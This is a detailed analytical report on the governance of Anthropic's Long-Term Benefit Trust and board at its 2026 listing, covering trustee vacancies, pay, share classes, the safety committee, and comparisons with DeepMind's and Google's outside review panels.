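| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President of the Carnegie Endowment, former California Supreme Court judge | January 2026 | Between August and October 2026 | 6 to 9 months | Took an executive job at Anthropic |
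| Ben Bernanke | Economist at the Brookings Institution, former chair of the Federal Reserve | July 2026 | | 4 months | |
| Christopher Stubbs | Physicist and former dean of science at Harvard | October 2026 | | 1 month | |

On 21 January 2026, Anthropic announced Cuéllar's appointment and said that Bahl and Robinson had finished their terms. Stubbs's arrival on 21 October filled one of two empty seats, according to UA.News' *Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*, which relayed a Fortune report.

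The five former trustees served an average of about 17 months. Directors of US public companies have a median tenure of 6.1 years, though the comparison is a little unfair because the trust is too new for anyone to have served more than three and a half years. The number of empty seats is more worrying than the short tenures.

| Period | Trustees in office | Empty seats | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
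| June to December 2023 | 5 | 0 | 6 months |
| December 2023 to April 2024 | 4 | 1 | 4 months |
| April 2024 to June 2025 | 3 | 2 | 14 months |
| June 2025 to January 2026 | 4 | 1 | 7 months |
| January to July 2026 | 3 | 2 | 6 months |
| July to October 2026 | 4, then 3 once Cuéllar left | 1, then 2 | 3 months |
| Since 21 October 2026 | 4 | 1 | 1 month |

The trust has had at least one vacancy for 35 of its 41 months. On average, each of its five seats has been empty more than a quarter of the time. For about 20 months the trust had only three trustees, so if they decide by simple majority, two people could have chosen a director of one of the world's most valuable private companies.

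The vacancies also left the trust inexperienced when its power grew. On 14 April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust had appointed Vas Narasimhan to the board and that its appointees now made up a majority. Shah was then the only trustee who had served at least a year. Kingston, a business ethicist who reviewed the trust's influence before the listing, answered "Kinda" to his own question of whether it really elected a majority as promised.

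Recruitment is slow because trustees need to understand AI and its effects on society, have no financial stake in Anthropic, and have outside jobs that do not conflict with the role. People with that knowledge are also useful to governments and AI companies. Matheny left because of his employer's policy work, Christiano left to work for the government, and Cuéllar left to work for Anthropic. None of the published reasons for leaving involves a dispute with the company.

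### Cuéllar's move to Anthropic

Cuéllar left the trust to become Anthropic's first Chief Global Affairs Officer, in charge of its policy work and relations with governments. Anthropic said the trust would choose his successor in the normal way. The company did not mention any waiting period between the two jobs.

Cuéllar is well qualified for the new post, having served in three presidential administrations and helped lead California's working group on frontier AI. Anthropic needed the help because its relationship with the Trump administration was difficult and the government had temporarily restricted exports of two of its models, according to Business Today's *Anthropic appoints Mariano Florentino Cuéllar as its first global affairs chief*.

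But the move shows a gap in the rules on trustees' finances. Trustees may not hold shares while they serve, but Anthropic has announced no rule against their taking a job soon afterwards that pays in shares. Anthropic has not said what it pays Cuéllar. For comparison, the restricted stock units it granted its chief financial officer in February 2026 would be worth about $155 million at the offering price of $83 a share. The hope of receiving even a small fraction of that would give a trustee a much stronger reason to please managers than the $400,000 fee gives them to resist.

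Nothing public suggests that the prospect of a job influenced Cuéllar as a trustee. But as one of three trustees at the time, he had a say in appointing Narasimhan, who now chairs the committee that oversees executives' pay and may later help set Cuéllar's. Managers also gained a colleague who knew the trustees' private views, and the trust lost its only former judge shortly before Anthropic published complicated new governance terms.

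Fidji Simo's move from OpenAI's board to its staff raised a similar problem, but Cuéllar's move is more serious because the trust's main protection is that its members have no financial interest in the company. Barring trustees from working for Anthropic for two years after they leave the trust would restore much of that protection. This would make the seats somewhat harder to fill, a real drawback when the trust already struggles to fill them, but a candidate who declined for that reason would probably have been a poor choice.

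### What trustees earn and what the trust costs

Anthropic pays each trustee $400,000 a year in cash and Shah another $25,000 for chairing the trust. Their pay cannot depend on Anthropic's profits or actions, and they may not buy or hold its shares. An ordinary Anthropic director's yearly package is also worth $425,000, but most of it is stock, so its value changes with the share price.

These terms remove most of the financial reason to favour profit over safety, but trustees still have a financial reason to keep the job. For someone who runs a charity or teaches at a university, $400,000 a year could rival their main salary. Trustees would lose that income if their colleagues did not reappoint them or if those with the power to end the trust did so, so the fee may make them a little less willing to provoke a confrontation.

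Anthropic paid the trust $8.4 million in the first nine months of 2026. Five trustees, including the chair, would cost about $1.5 million over that period. The trust never had five trustees in that time, and those who served would have earned about $1 million if the current fee applied throughout.

At least $6.9 million therefore went to something other than trustees' fees. Financial Express, which reported the $8.4 million total, gave no breakdown. It described the money as funding for the trust, separate from Shah's own pay, so possibly none of the total went to fees.

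Lawyers probably account for part of it. Wilson Sonsini, whose lawyers helped design the trust in 2023, represents Anthropic on the prospectus, so the trustees needed their own advisers when the company rewrote its governance terms for the listing. The trust was also recruiting trustees and directors, and it may employ staff, pay for insurance or be building up a reserve.

The breakdown of spending matters because trustees with other jobs need help to question a company as complicated as Anthropic. If the trust spent the $6.9 million on staff at $500,000 a year each, it could employ about 18 people. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has no staff of its own. If most of the money went to lawyers for the listing, the trustees may know no more about Anthropic's models than they did before.

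The cost is trivial for Anthropic, at about 0.025% of its $33.24 billion revenue in the same nine months. But because the company supplies the money, it could weaken the trust by cutting the budget, even if the trust's voting rights stayed the same. Anthropic could prevent this by guaranteeing a minimum budget and publishing what the trust spends.

HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that Shah will also be one of the first managers of the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, to which the company has pledged at least 5% of its stock. At the offering price, 5% of the shares outstanding would be worth about $55 billion. Shah would not own this stock, but his role complicates the ban on shares because the fund can do more good when Anthropic's share price rises. The OpenAI Foundation has the same conflict. Anthropic could avoid it by choosing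 a fund manager who is not a trustee.

### How much of the trust's design is secret

For most of the trust's life, outsiders could not read the agreement that governs it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that anyone who did read it might immediately conclude that the trust had no real power. The trustees' job is to act against people with enormous amounts of money at stake, and even well-meaning lawyers could easily write rules that fail under that pressure. Anthropic had disclosed that stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent, but its announcement did not specify the majority they would need.

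The prospectus resolves much of this objection because it describes the governance structure, its risks and the powers of each class of stock, and investors can sue if those descriptions are materially false. Investors therefore have more than a blog post's promise that the trust can elect and remove directors.

Anthropic has not published how the trustees use their rights, how often they meet, or whether they have ever rejected a board candidate whom managers wanted. Kolter's sworn testimony gives some evidence that OpenAI's committee has delayed models, but there is no comparable evidence that Anthropic's trustees have ever changed a management decision.

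### Who can overrule the trustees

When Anthropic filed confidentially for its listing in June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on an academic paper that considered its structure better than OpenAI's but pointed out that a supermajority of investors could end the trust. Anthropic had defended this override from the start. It called the trust an experiment and thought it was unlikely to get the design right the first time. The required majority would rise as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. The lawyers who helped design the trust wrote in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance that the override also protects stockholders against the trustees' actions.

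Trustees choose their own successors, which is a reasonable argument for having some kind of override. Without one, a foolish or corrupt group could stay in control indefinitely. But the people who can use the override may be the same people who lose money when the trustees do their job.

The listing largely removed the threat to the trust from outside investors. Holders of ordinary shares have 49.9% of general votes, so they cannot win a vote against the trust without the co-founders. The co-founders are now the greater threat. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that they can overrule the trust if they act with the employees, who will receive a special class of stock with votes only on limited matters. Each employee's votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity.

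The directors supervise two of the founders, Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, the president. These two cannot use the founders' share on their own, because each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it. But if the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei, the other founders might well take his side.

The need for employees' support may not be much of an obstacle to an override either. Within days of Sam Altman's dismissal, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. If Anthropic's employees were as loyal to their chief executive, the founders could quickly gather the support they needed. Employees who have pledged their shares to charity may worry less about their own wealth, but they would still want their gifts to be worth more.

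The trust would find it difficult to dismiss Anthropic's chief executive. It cannot do so itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, so it would need a majority of directors. HeadTopics reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors alone, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, to appoint or remove its fourth. If that director supported the chief executive, the trust could not replace them without the committee's agreement. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that the trust could hold Anthropic to account on AI safety only up to a point.

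Anthropic says in its prospectus, quoted by Reuters, that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and they might resist commercial pressure better than a changing group of part-time trustees would. On this view, the trust matters most after the founders leave, when their special share disappears and the trustees hold the most power in the company. Mowshowitz expects that to happen well after AI has advanced far enough to transform the world, so the trustees would gain their full power too late for the most important decisions.

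The strength of the trust depends largely on the founders' judgment and commitment to safety. If they stay committed, the trustees are a useful backup and will rarely need to oppose them. If competition or the temptation of enormous wealth corrupts their judgment, the trustees can resist only while the founders are divided or employees refuse to support the founders.

The prospectus also covers the possibility of the trust's stock disappearing or passing to someone with no commitment to the mission. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on Anthropic's public benefit purpose. Those provisions are a weak substitute for the trustees, because the law gives directors so much freedom to balance the public benefit against profit.

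Some investors object to the trust for the opposite reason. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expected the listing to put increasing pressure on Anthropic's unusual structure. Critics told Fortune that the trust and the founders' votes together could leave public shareholders with little influence over strategy. These critics are right that they lack power, but most of the power they have lost has gone to the founders.

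### The loss of AI safety specialists

Christiano was the only original trustee whose main work was technical research on AI safety. Nobody with that background has served since he left in April 2024, although Anthropic still listed AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise on the cover of its prospectus. When it appointed Bernanke in July 2026, it omitted AI safety from its description of the four trustees' collective experience, which listed global health, national security, law, policy and economics.

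Of the trustees, Stubbs has the background closest to AI safety research. He helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. He also belongs to JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government on defence and technology, and he has written about how AI models can give researchers different answers to the same question. He should be able to tell whether an experiment supports a claim about a model's safety, but he has not spent his career studying how models deceive people or escape human control.

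Anthropic says it chooses trustees for expertise in a wide range of fields. A good argument for this is that the trustees' main job is to choose directors, and Shah or Bernanke may judge a candidate's character and independence better than a machine learning researcher would. Fontaine also knows the government side of AI, and Anthropic cited AI's growing effect on national security as a reason for appointing him.

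The argument is weaker for the trustees' other job, advising on critical decisions about AI risks. If Anthropic's managers and outside researchers disagreed about whether a new model was safe, none of the four trustees could draw on long experience in AI safety. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust still looked like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Appointing an AI safety researcher to the empty fifth seat would largely correct this and restore the range of expertise that Anthropic described to investors.

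## The directors whom the trust elects to Anthropic's board

Since 2024 Anthropic's trust has put at least three, and probably four, business executives on the company's board. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026. Anthropic completed its listing on 19 November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and his seat was apparently still empty then. The trust has the right to elect four of the seven directors, but at the time of the listing the directors it had chosen held at most three of the six occupied seats.

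### Four appointments in two years

Anthropic originally planned for the trust to elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached certain milestones. Its lawyers described this plan for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance in 2023. That December, an Anthropic spokesperson said in TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the trust already elected one director.

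Kreps, co-founder and chief executive of the data software company Confluent, joined about five months later as the trust's choice. Anthropic announced at the same time that Luke Muehlhauser was leaving the board to focus on his AI policy work at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raises the suspicion that the trust had filled its first seat late. When Muehlhauser left, the board lost an outside director who studied AI's risks for a living, and none of the later appointments replaced that expertise.

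The trust appointed Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix, in May 2025. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, cited his leadership, his philanthropy and his commitment to "addressing AI's societal challenges", according to Advanced Television's *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board* (2025). Hastings had sat on the boards of Facebook and Microsoft, and had given Bowdoin College $50 million for research into how AI will change work, relationships and education. These subjects are serious, but they differ from the catastrophic risks that led Anthropic to create the trust.

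Chris Liddell joined in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) emphasised his three decades of senior leadership, which included running the finances of Microsoft and General Motors and serving as deputy White House chief of staff in Donald Trump's first term. He had also played a key role in taking General Motors public, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). That experience became relevant when Anthropic filed confidentially for its own listing in June.

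The trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board on 14 April. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry, and compared this with Anthropic's task of getting powerful technology to people safely. Anthropic said that the trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board.

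The trust took 34 months to elect a majority of the board, counting from June 2023, when its first trustees took office. This was well within Anthropic's four-year limit, which Kingston says ends in September 2027. The board had meanwhile grown from five seats to seven, so a majority required four directors instead of three.

### A majority that lasted 38 days

Kreps stepped down on 22 May, leaving three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. The most detailed account of how his departure changed the board is *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post based on the company's certificate of incorporation. The author presumes that Kreps had a conflict of interest.

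Under the certificate in force in October, the chief executive broke ties, as long as he was a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. If the trust's three directors had wanted to delay a model and the other three had not, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie in his own favour. He could not have used the tie-break to save his own job, but a motion to dismiss him would fail on a tied vote anyway. It could pass by three votes to two only if he also had to stay out of the main vote. Anthropic may have changed the rule since, as loops expected the company to amend its certificate again just before the listing.

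It is also slightly unclear whether the trust ever chose four directors. Anthropic named the trust when it announced Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, but did not say who had elected Liddell. Kingston thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as the fourth. In that case, the majority announced in April included one of the managers whom the board supervises. loops counted the seats and concluded that the trust had elected Liddell. Common stockholders elected two directors, who must have been the Amodeis. Preferred stockholders, mainly investors from earlier funding rounds, elected Yasmin Razavi, and the trust elected the remaining four, including Liddell. This argument is better because it starts from the seats that each group of stockholders controlled. Anthropic could easily have settled the question in its February announcement.

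Even four directors may not always have been enough to approve a decision. Earlier versions of the certificate required either 61% of the directors or the preferred stockholders' director, Razavi, to approve certain matters, which Anthropic listed in an unpublished agreement. Four of seven directors is 57%, so while that rule applied, the trust's directors needed a fifth vote or Razavi's consent to approve anything on the list. Anthropic had removed the rule by October 2026.

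The trust could at any time have regained the majority that Anthropic had promised by electing one director to Kreps's seat. Suitable candidates are scarce, and anyone who joined would have had to take on legal responsibility for a prospectus within weeks. In the six months between Kreps's resignation and the listing, the trustees recruited two new trustees, Ben Bernanke and Christopher Stubbs, but apparently no director. Anthropic's *Announcements* page showed no new director among its recent entries up to 10 November.

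During those months Anthropic settled the governance terms for its listing, including the special share that gives the co-founders 50.1% of general votes. Under Delaware law, a company's board must approve this kind of change to its certificate. If the seat was empty when the board voted, the trust's directors were not a majority of the board that approved the share. Anthropic has not published how any director voted.

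The table shows the board at the listing, as far as public accounts from October and November establish it.

| Director | Main position | Who elects the seat | Known roles on the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Founders and other stockholders | |
| Daniela Amodei | President of Anthropic | Founders and other stockholders | Chair of the board, member of the nominating committee |
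| Yasmin Razavi | Investor at Spark Capital | Founders and other stockholders | |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | Trust | Lead independent director |
| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | Trust, by inference | Member of the safety and risk committee |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | Trust | Chair of the compensation committee, member of the safety and risk committee |
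| Apparently vacant since May 2026 | | Trust | |

A lead independent director usually runs the meetings that managers do not attend and speaks for the outside directors. The role makes Hastings important because the board's chair is both an executive and the chief executive's sister.

### Who votes for the other directors

Anthropic has five classes of stock, which separate the right to choose directors from the right to share in the company's profits.

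| Class | Main holders | Votes on directors | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | Together cast 49.9% of votes on the three seats outside the trust's control | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | Casts 50.1% of votes on the same three seats | No |
| T | The trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| N | Strategic partners such as Google and Amazon | None in ordinary elections | Yes |
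| E | Employees other than the co-founders | May vote only on certain limited matters | No |

Class N shares generally become voting Class A shares when their holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. Mowshowitz adds that the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund will also hold Class N shares, so it cannot vote its large stake for or against the founders.

The co-founders control the three other seats through the Class F share, and a majority of them decides how to vote it. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four founders can therefore elect all three directors. Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they cannot change the result "regardless of how they vote".

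The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express lists between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares for each of them, worth about $20 billion apiece at the offering price of $83. When they vote the same way, they therefore hold somewhat more than 50.1% of the vote. Dario and Daniela Amodei both sit on the board, and holding back a profitable model could reduce the value of each one's shares by far more than any outside director will ever receive in fees.

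The trust's power makes Anthropic a controlled company, and Anthropic used the resulting exemption to put its president on the nominating committee, as KSL reported. The trust's control has thus indirectly given a manager more influence over who becomes a director. That influence may extend to one of the trust's own seats, because the committee must consent to the trust's choice of a fourth director. If the vacancy is that fourth seat, the trustees cannot regain their majority without the committee's consent.

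Under Delaware law, directors owe their duties to the company and its stockholders as a whole, whoever elected them, so the trust's directors do not serve as its representatives. Narasimhan, chosen by trustees who hold no shares, and Razavi, originally chosen by investors, must therefore apply the same balance between profit and public benefit. The practical difference is that the trust can remove Narasimhan but not Razavi.

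Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap "Yes, I think we could" when asked whether the company could have a crisis like OpenAI's in November 2023. The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, so in a confrontation it would have to rely on the directors, who might refuse to act even if every trustee wanted them to.

### What the directors receive

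Before September 2026, Anthropic had no formal policy on paying its outside directors. Financial Express found no pay for Narasimhan in the prospectus's 2025 figures, but he didn't join until April 2026. Kreps served his entire two years without a policy, so anything he received must have come from an individual arrangement.

The September policy pays $100,000 a year in cash and $325,000 in stock, with the first stock awards due at the 2027 annual meeting. The extra $30,000 for chairing the compensation committee would bring Narasimhan's total to $455,000 a year.

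Any shares or options that the directors received earlier could be worth much more. US securities rules require a prospectus to list each director's holdings, but press coverage has focused on the founders and executives, and no report found so far gives figures for Hastings, Liddell or Narasimhan. In February 2026, Anthropic granted its chief financial officer options to buy shares at $17.66 each. A director given 10,000 options on the same terms would have had a paper gain of about $650,000 at the offering price, twice the value of a year's stock award under the new policy. There is no evidence that any director received such a grant.

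Anthropic presents the trustees' lack of equity as part of what makes them independent of its managers and investors, but the directors whom the trustees elect, including the two who oversee safety, will receive most of their pay in equity.

Directors must consider stockholders' returns along with everything else, and a modest shareholding gives them a reason to do that properly. The trustees are supposed to correct the board if it gives too much weight to money, so it makes sense for them to hold no stock. But this arrangement depends on the trustees noticing the problem in time. When a model is nearly ready, the directors will probably have to decide whether to release it, and a director who discovers a fault in its safeguards will own stock that a delay could make less valuable.

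A director who had kept four annual awards would own $1.3 million in stock if the share price had not changed, and a delay that cut the price by a tenth would cost that director $130,000. That loss is unlikely to influence Hastings, a billionaire, but it would matter more to an academic safety researcher, the kind of director Anthropic's board lacks. Anthropic could pay members of the safety and risk committee the whole $425,000 in cash, as it pays its trustees, at no extra cost.

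### Experienced executives or AI safety specialists

Anthropic is now the sort of company that experienced executives know how to supervise. Mowshowitz puts its workforce at about 5,300 at the end of September 2026. It had also committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, almost all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. If directors cannot judge whether Anthropic can afford those contracts, the company could get into financial trouble and be less able to turn down revenue from a dangerous product. Liddell is an obvious person to ask about the contracts, and few AI researchers could replace him in that role.

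Executives of this standing also have more authority in a dispute. OpenAI's outside directors lost in 2023 partly because employees and investors did not know them and had little reason to believe them over Sam Altman. Both groups would listen to Hastings. None of the trust's three remaining directors needs Anthropic's fees or a job from its chief executive, and all of them have spent years questioning specialists whose work they could not do.

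Narasimhan's experience is the most relevant to safety. Drug companies test new medicines on small groups of people before large ones, and outside experts commonly watch the results and recommend stopping a trial that is causing harm. An AI developer could use similar methods to widen access to a new model gradually. But drug companies also need a regulator's approval before they can sell a medicine, and Narasimhan has spent his career preparing cases for others to approve or reject. At Anthropic, his committee may be the closest thing to that regulator, and it has far less evidence and far fewer staff than a real one.

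The critics are concerned about who can judge the quality of the evidence. Kingston quotes an early complaint by Zach Stein-Perlman, a writer on AI governance, that the trust had lost its AI safety experts and was putting people from other fields on the board, which he called "maybe quite concerning". Later appointments did not resolve this concern, because none of the outside directors has made a career of studying how AI models deceive their users, hide their abilities or escape control.

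One board member, Dario Amodei, has deep technical knowledge of AI and led research at OpenAI before founding Anthropic. But the outside directors are supposed to supervise him. If Anthropic's researchers told the board that he was wrong to release a model, the outside directors would have to choose between experts without one of their own, and Amodei would be the most persuasive of those experts. They can hire outside advisers, but only if they recognise that they need advice.

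The critics are right about this gap, but that does not mean the trust chose the wrong people. A board of seven needs financial and managerial experience, and it also has room for at least one safety specialist. The objection to Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan is really that all three have this kind of background. Kreps's seat gave the trustees a chance to correct that, which they had apparently still not used by the time of the listing.

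### The safety and risk committee

Anthropic's board has set up a safety and risk committee, which consisted of Narasimhan and Liddell when the company filed its prospectus in October 2026. Nasdaq requires listed companies to have an audit committee but not a safety committee, so Anthropic was free to decide what this committee would do.

The committee has no known public charter, so it is unclear whether its members can stop a release, see safety test results before managers summarise them, meet safety staff in private or hire their own experts. A committee with all of these powers could be a serious check on managers, but one without them might only receive a quarterly presentation. OpenAI's equivalent committee, by contrast, has the right to approve releases under agreements with the attorneys general, whose terms are public.

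If Liddell is one of the trust's directors, the trust elects both members of the committee. This is the committee's most promising feature, because trustees unhappy with its work could replace its members. It also means the committee has no managers, unlike the nominating committee.

The trustees may know more about the board's work than Anthropic's early announcements suggested. Weinberg, a reporter at The Information, wrote in August 2026 that they often attend board meetings and advise on policy and safety, citing a person familiar with the matter. Anthropic must also notify the trust before certain major steps. According to loops, the certificate gives the transfer of a sufficiently capable model as one example. Loops presumes that the notice is meant to give the trust time to act through its directors. Attending meetings would help the trustees judge whether Narasimhan and Liddell ask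 hard questions, but it would not help them detect bad information if managers gave the same papers to trustees and directors.

Two members are too few for this work. If they disagree, the committee cannot reach a majority, and the question presumably goes to the full board, where the managers have votes. Either member could also easily be unavailable during an incident lasting several days, because both have other commitments. Narasimhan runs Novartis, sits on the board of the US drug industry's trade association and chairs another Anthropic committee. Liddell is a director of the fusion energy company Commonwealth Fusion Systems and chairs an environmental foundation in New Zealand.

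Narasimhan may also have a commercial conflict. Anthropic sells Claude to healthcare and life sciences companies, and he believes AI can speed up drug discovery. A drug company like Novartis gains from having the most capable model early, while people outside the industry bear much of the risk that the same model will help someone make a biological weapon. This does not disqualify him, and he may understand that danger better than most directors. But Anthropic should disclose any business with Novartis and explain when he would recuse himself.

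### What the board is known to have done about safety

Anthropic's main safety rules are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which links the company's precautions to the capabilities of its models. Under earlier versions, the chief executive and another executive responsible for the policy decided whether to release a model. They sent the board and the trustees reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards before releasing it. Changes to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with the trust.

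This gave the outside directors a much stronger formal role in writing the rules than in applying them. They could object after reading a report, and the board could always overrule the chief executive or dismiss him. But the release did not depend on their consent, so they could prevent it only by starting a confrontation. Directors with an approval right can withhold approval until managers answer their questions.

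The most important known change to the policy came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new version took effect eleven days after Liddell joined and seven weeks before the trust's appointees became a majority. The trust had elected at most three of the six directors by then, so its appointees could not have blocked the change on their own. If they supported it, their reasons would help show how executives from other industries weigh safety against competition. Anthropic has not disclosed their votes or the trustees' advice.

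Anthropic said in August 2026 that it had halted external cybersecurity tests of its models and paused some riskier training for several weeks. We found no public account of whether the directors ordered this, approved it or heard about it afterwards. As with OpenAI's pauses, the decision does not by itself show that outside directors influenced it.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it called its most capable models for demanding technical work, on 9 November and began marketing its shares to investors the next day. The timing created an obvious temptation to hurry the models out to help the share sale, though there is no evidence that the company did so. A safety and risk committee exists for this kind of situation. A short statement that its members had reviewed the models before release would have been reassuring, but none has been found.

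On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe and under human control, and added that it would not bend to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The passages it quotes from his message do not mention the board. His promise does not specify who decides when Anthropic is confident enough, and only the directors could overrule him if he decided too soon.

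The directors whom the trust elects would have some legal cover if they delayed or abandoned an opportunity for the sake of Anthropic's public benefit purpose. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that this purpose might lead it to do so at the expense of the share price, NDTV Profit reported. A stockholder who bought shares after that warning would find it harder to claim that a delay was unexpected.

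The directors could also delay a new flagship model for a few months without endangering the company, though the delay would be expensive. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale and a private placement should have added about $105 billion. The total is more than three times the $69.8 billion in purchases and leases that fall due within 12 months.

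A longer pause would be much harder because Anthropic's total commitments are more than 25 times its revenue over the previous 12 months, and it can meet them only if its sales keep growing very quickly. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to use AI to build better AI, and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't. By agreeing to these commitments, the directors may already have limited how long they could hold back a future model. Nothing public shows whether the safety and risk committee had any say in them.

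## Outside reviewers and ordinary boards at Google, Meta and xAI

At Google, Meta and xAI, no outside trustee or safety committee has a known right to stop the release of an AI model. Google twice asked outsiders to review its work, but they had no seats on its board and little power over its decisions. Otherwise these companies rely on ordinary boards and on founders with enough votes to choose the directors.

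### DeepMind Health's reviewers

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. Two years later DeepMind opened a health division, whose app, Streams, alerted hospital staff to patients with acute kidney injury. DeepMind expected people to worry about a Google company handling patients' records, so it asked nine prominent outsiders to scrutinise the division. Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament, chaired the panel, which included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet.

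The reviewers had more freedom than most company directors. Huppert recalls in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* that they could see anything except confidential patient data and could publish anything they liked. They hired a security firm to examine the app's code and the data centre, then published the firm's full report, including the few minor flaws it found. They also commissioned legal advice, at DeepMind's expense, on whether DeepMind's agreement with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had put the company in breach of data protection law. The lawyers concluded that it had not, and in July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found fault with the trust instead.

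DeepMind budgeted £50,000 for the panel's work, and another £9,315 was spent on it, according to Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren’t clear how it uses health data*. The reviewers were at first unpaid, as a sign of their independence. Huppert told Quartz that working unpaid had become unsustainable for some of them. DeepMind then agreed to pay each reviewer £6,157 a year, the fee for a non-executive director in the National Health Service, for attending at least three of the four meetings held each year.

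The reviewers agreed other terms at the same time, described in their second annual report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018). Appointments would last one year, with up to three years suggested. DeepMind would get at least five working days' notice of anything the panel published outside its annual report, which was reasonable. But DeepMind's head of applied AI would make the final decision on each new reviewer, so he could gradually replace difficult reviewers with agreeable ones, even if he never interfered with a report.

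The panel could not force DeepMind to act, but publicity got some results. DeepMind dealt with the security flaws and put new hospital contracts on its website. But in 2018 the panel complained, for the second year running, that DeepMind Health had not properly explained its relationship with its owner, Google.

Broad access was also of limited use when the reviewers did not ask the right questions. Changes in DeepMind's plans for the Royal Free were close to the centre of the public controversy, but Quartz reported that Eileen Burbidge, answering for the panel, said its members had not discussed them with the company.

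The panel's work stopped after two and a half years, when a reorganisation abolished DeepMind Health. Its research returned to the main laboratory and its hospital products went to Google Health, and Huppert says neither adopted a similar panel. The reviewers could investigate an app's code in detail, but because they were free to publish, DeepMind could not tell them about confidential matters at Alphabet, Google's parent company, which would decide the panel's future.

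Huppert thinks the panel improved DeepMind Health but did not show the public that it was trustworthy. He is not a neutral judge of his own panel, but DeepMind Health did let these outsiders commission a security audit and publish the results, which few companies would allow.

### Google's nine-day council

Google's next attempt covered far more of its work and gave outsiders much less access. On 26 March 2019, Google announced a council of eight people to advise it on problems such as facial recognition (Walker, 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*). They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson and William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state. The council was to meet four times that year, and Google planned to publish a summary of its discussions. Walker did not mention pay, a budget, a right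 to see internal documents or power over any product.

Almost a thousand Google employees, academics and others signed a letter against the council's membership, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). The staff campaign targeted Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Inquirer's *Google disbands artificial intelligence ethics board* (2019) reported that the choice of a drone company executive also revived concerns about military uses of AI. Alessandro Acquisti, a privacy researcher, withdrew within days. Google closed the council on 4 April, nine days after announcing it.

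Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, conclude from cases like this that a company can ruin an ethics board by choosing its first members badly. They suggest having a special committee with enough time and expertise choose them. That might have saved Google's council, but the council could still only have given advice. The employees who opposed it had no formal role, but they changed Google's plans more than its members had a chance to.

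### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

For years after the sale to Google, DeepMind's founders negotiated for a separate legal structure, possibly of the kind nonprofits use, which would have been a much stronger safeguard than a panel of reviewers. They thought no single company should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had refused and the talks had ended.

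DeepMind's founders were in a weak position because Google already owned the laboratory and paid for its research. Anthropic's early investors, by contrast, knew about its planned trust when they invested. Founders who want outsiders to have real power over their company probably have to arrange it before they sell.

DeepMind also had an internal Institutional Review Committee, which Schuett and colleagues say played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, the company's system for predicting protein shapes. Employees on such a committee can get information more easily than outsiders. But their managers can disband the committee, and members who oppose a profitable project may damage their careers.

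### How much power companies give to outside boards

Schuett and colleagues compare several boards that companies have set up to influence their own ethical conduct. The table combines their account with the details of Google's two experiments. Axon, the third company in the table, makes Taser stun guns and other police equipment.

| Outside body | Members | Pay | Power | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
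| DeepMind Health's reviewers | 9 | None at first, then £6,157 a year | Could investigate and publish | Ended when DeepMind Health closed in 2018 |
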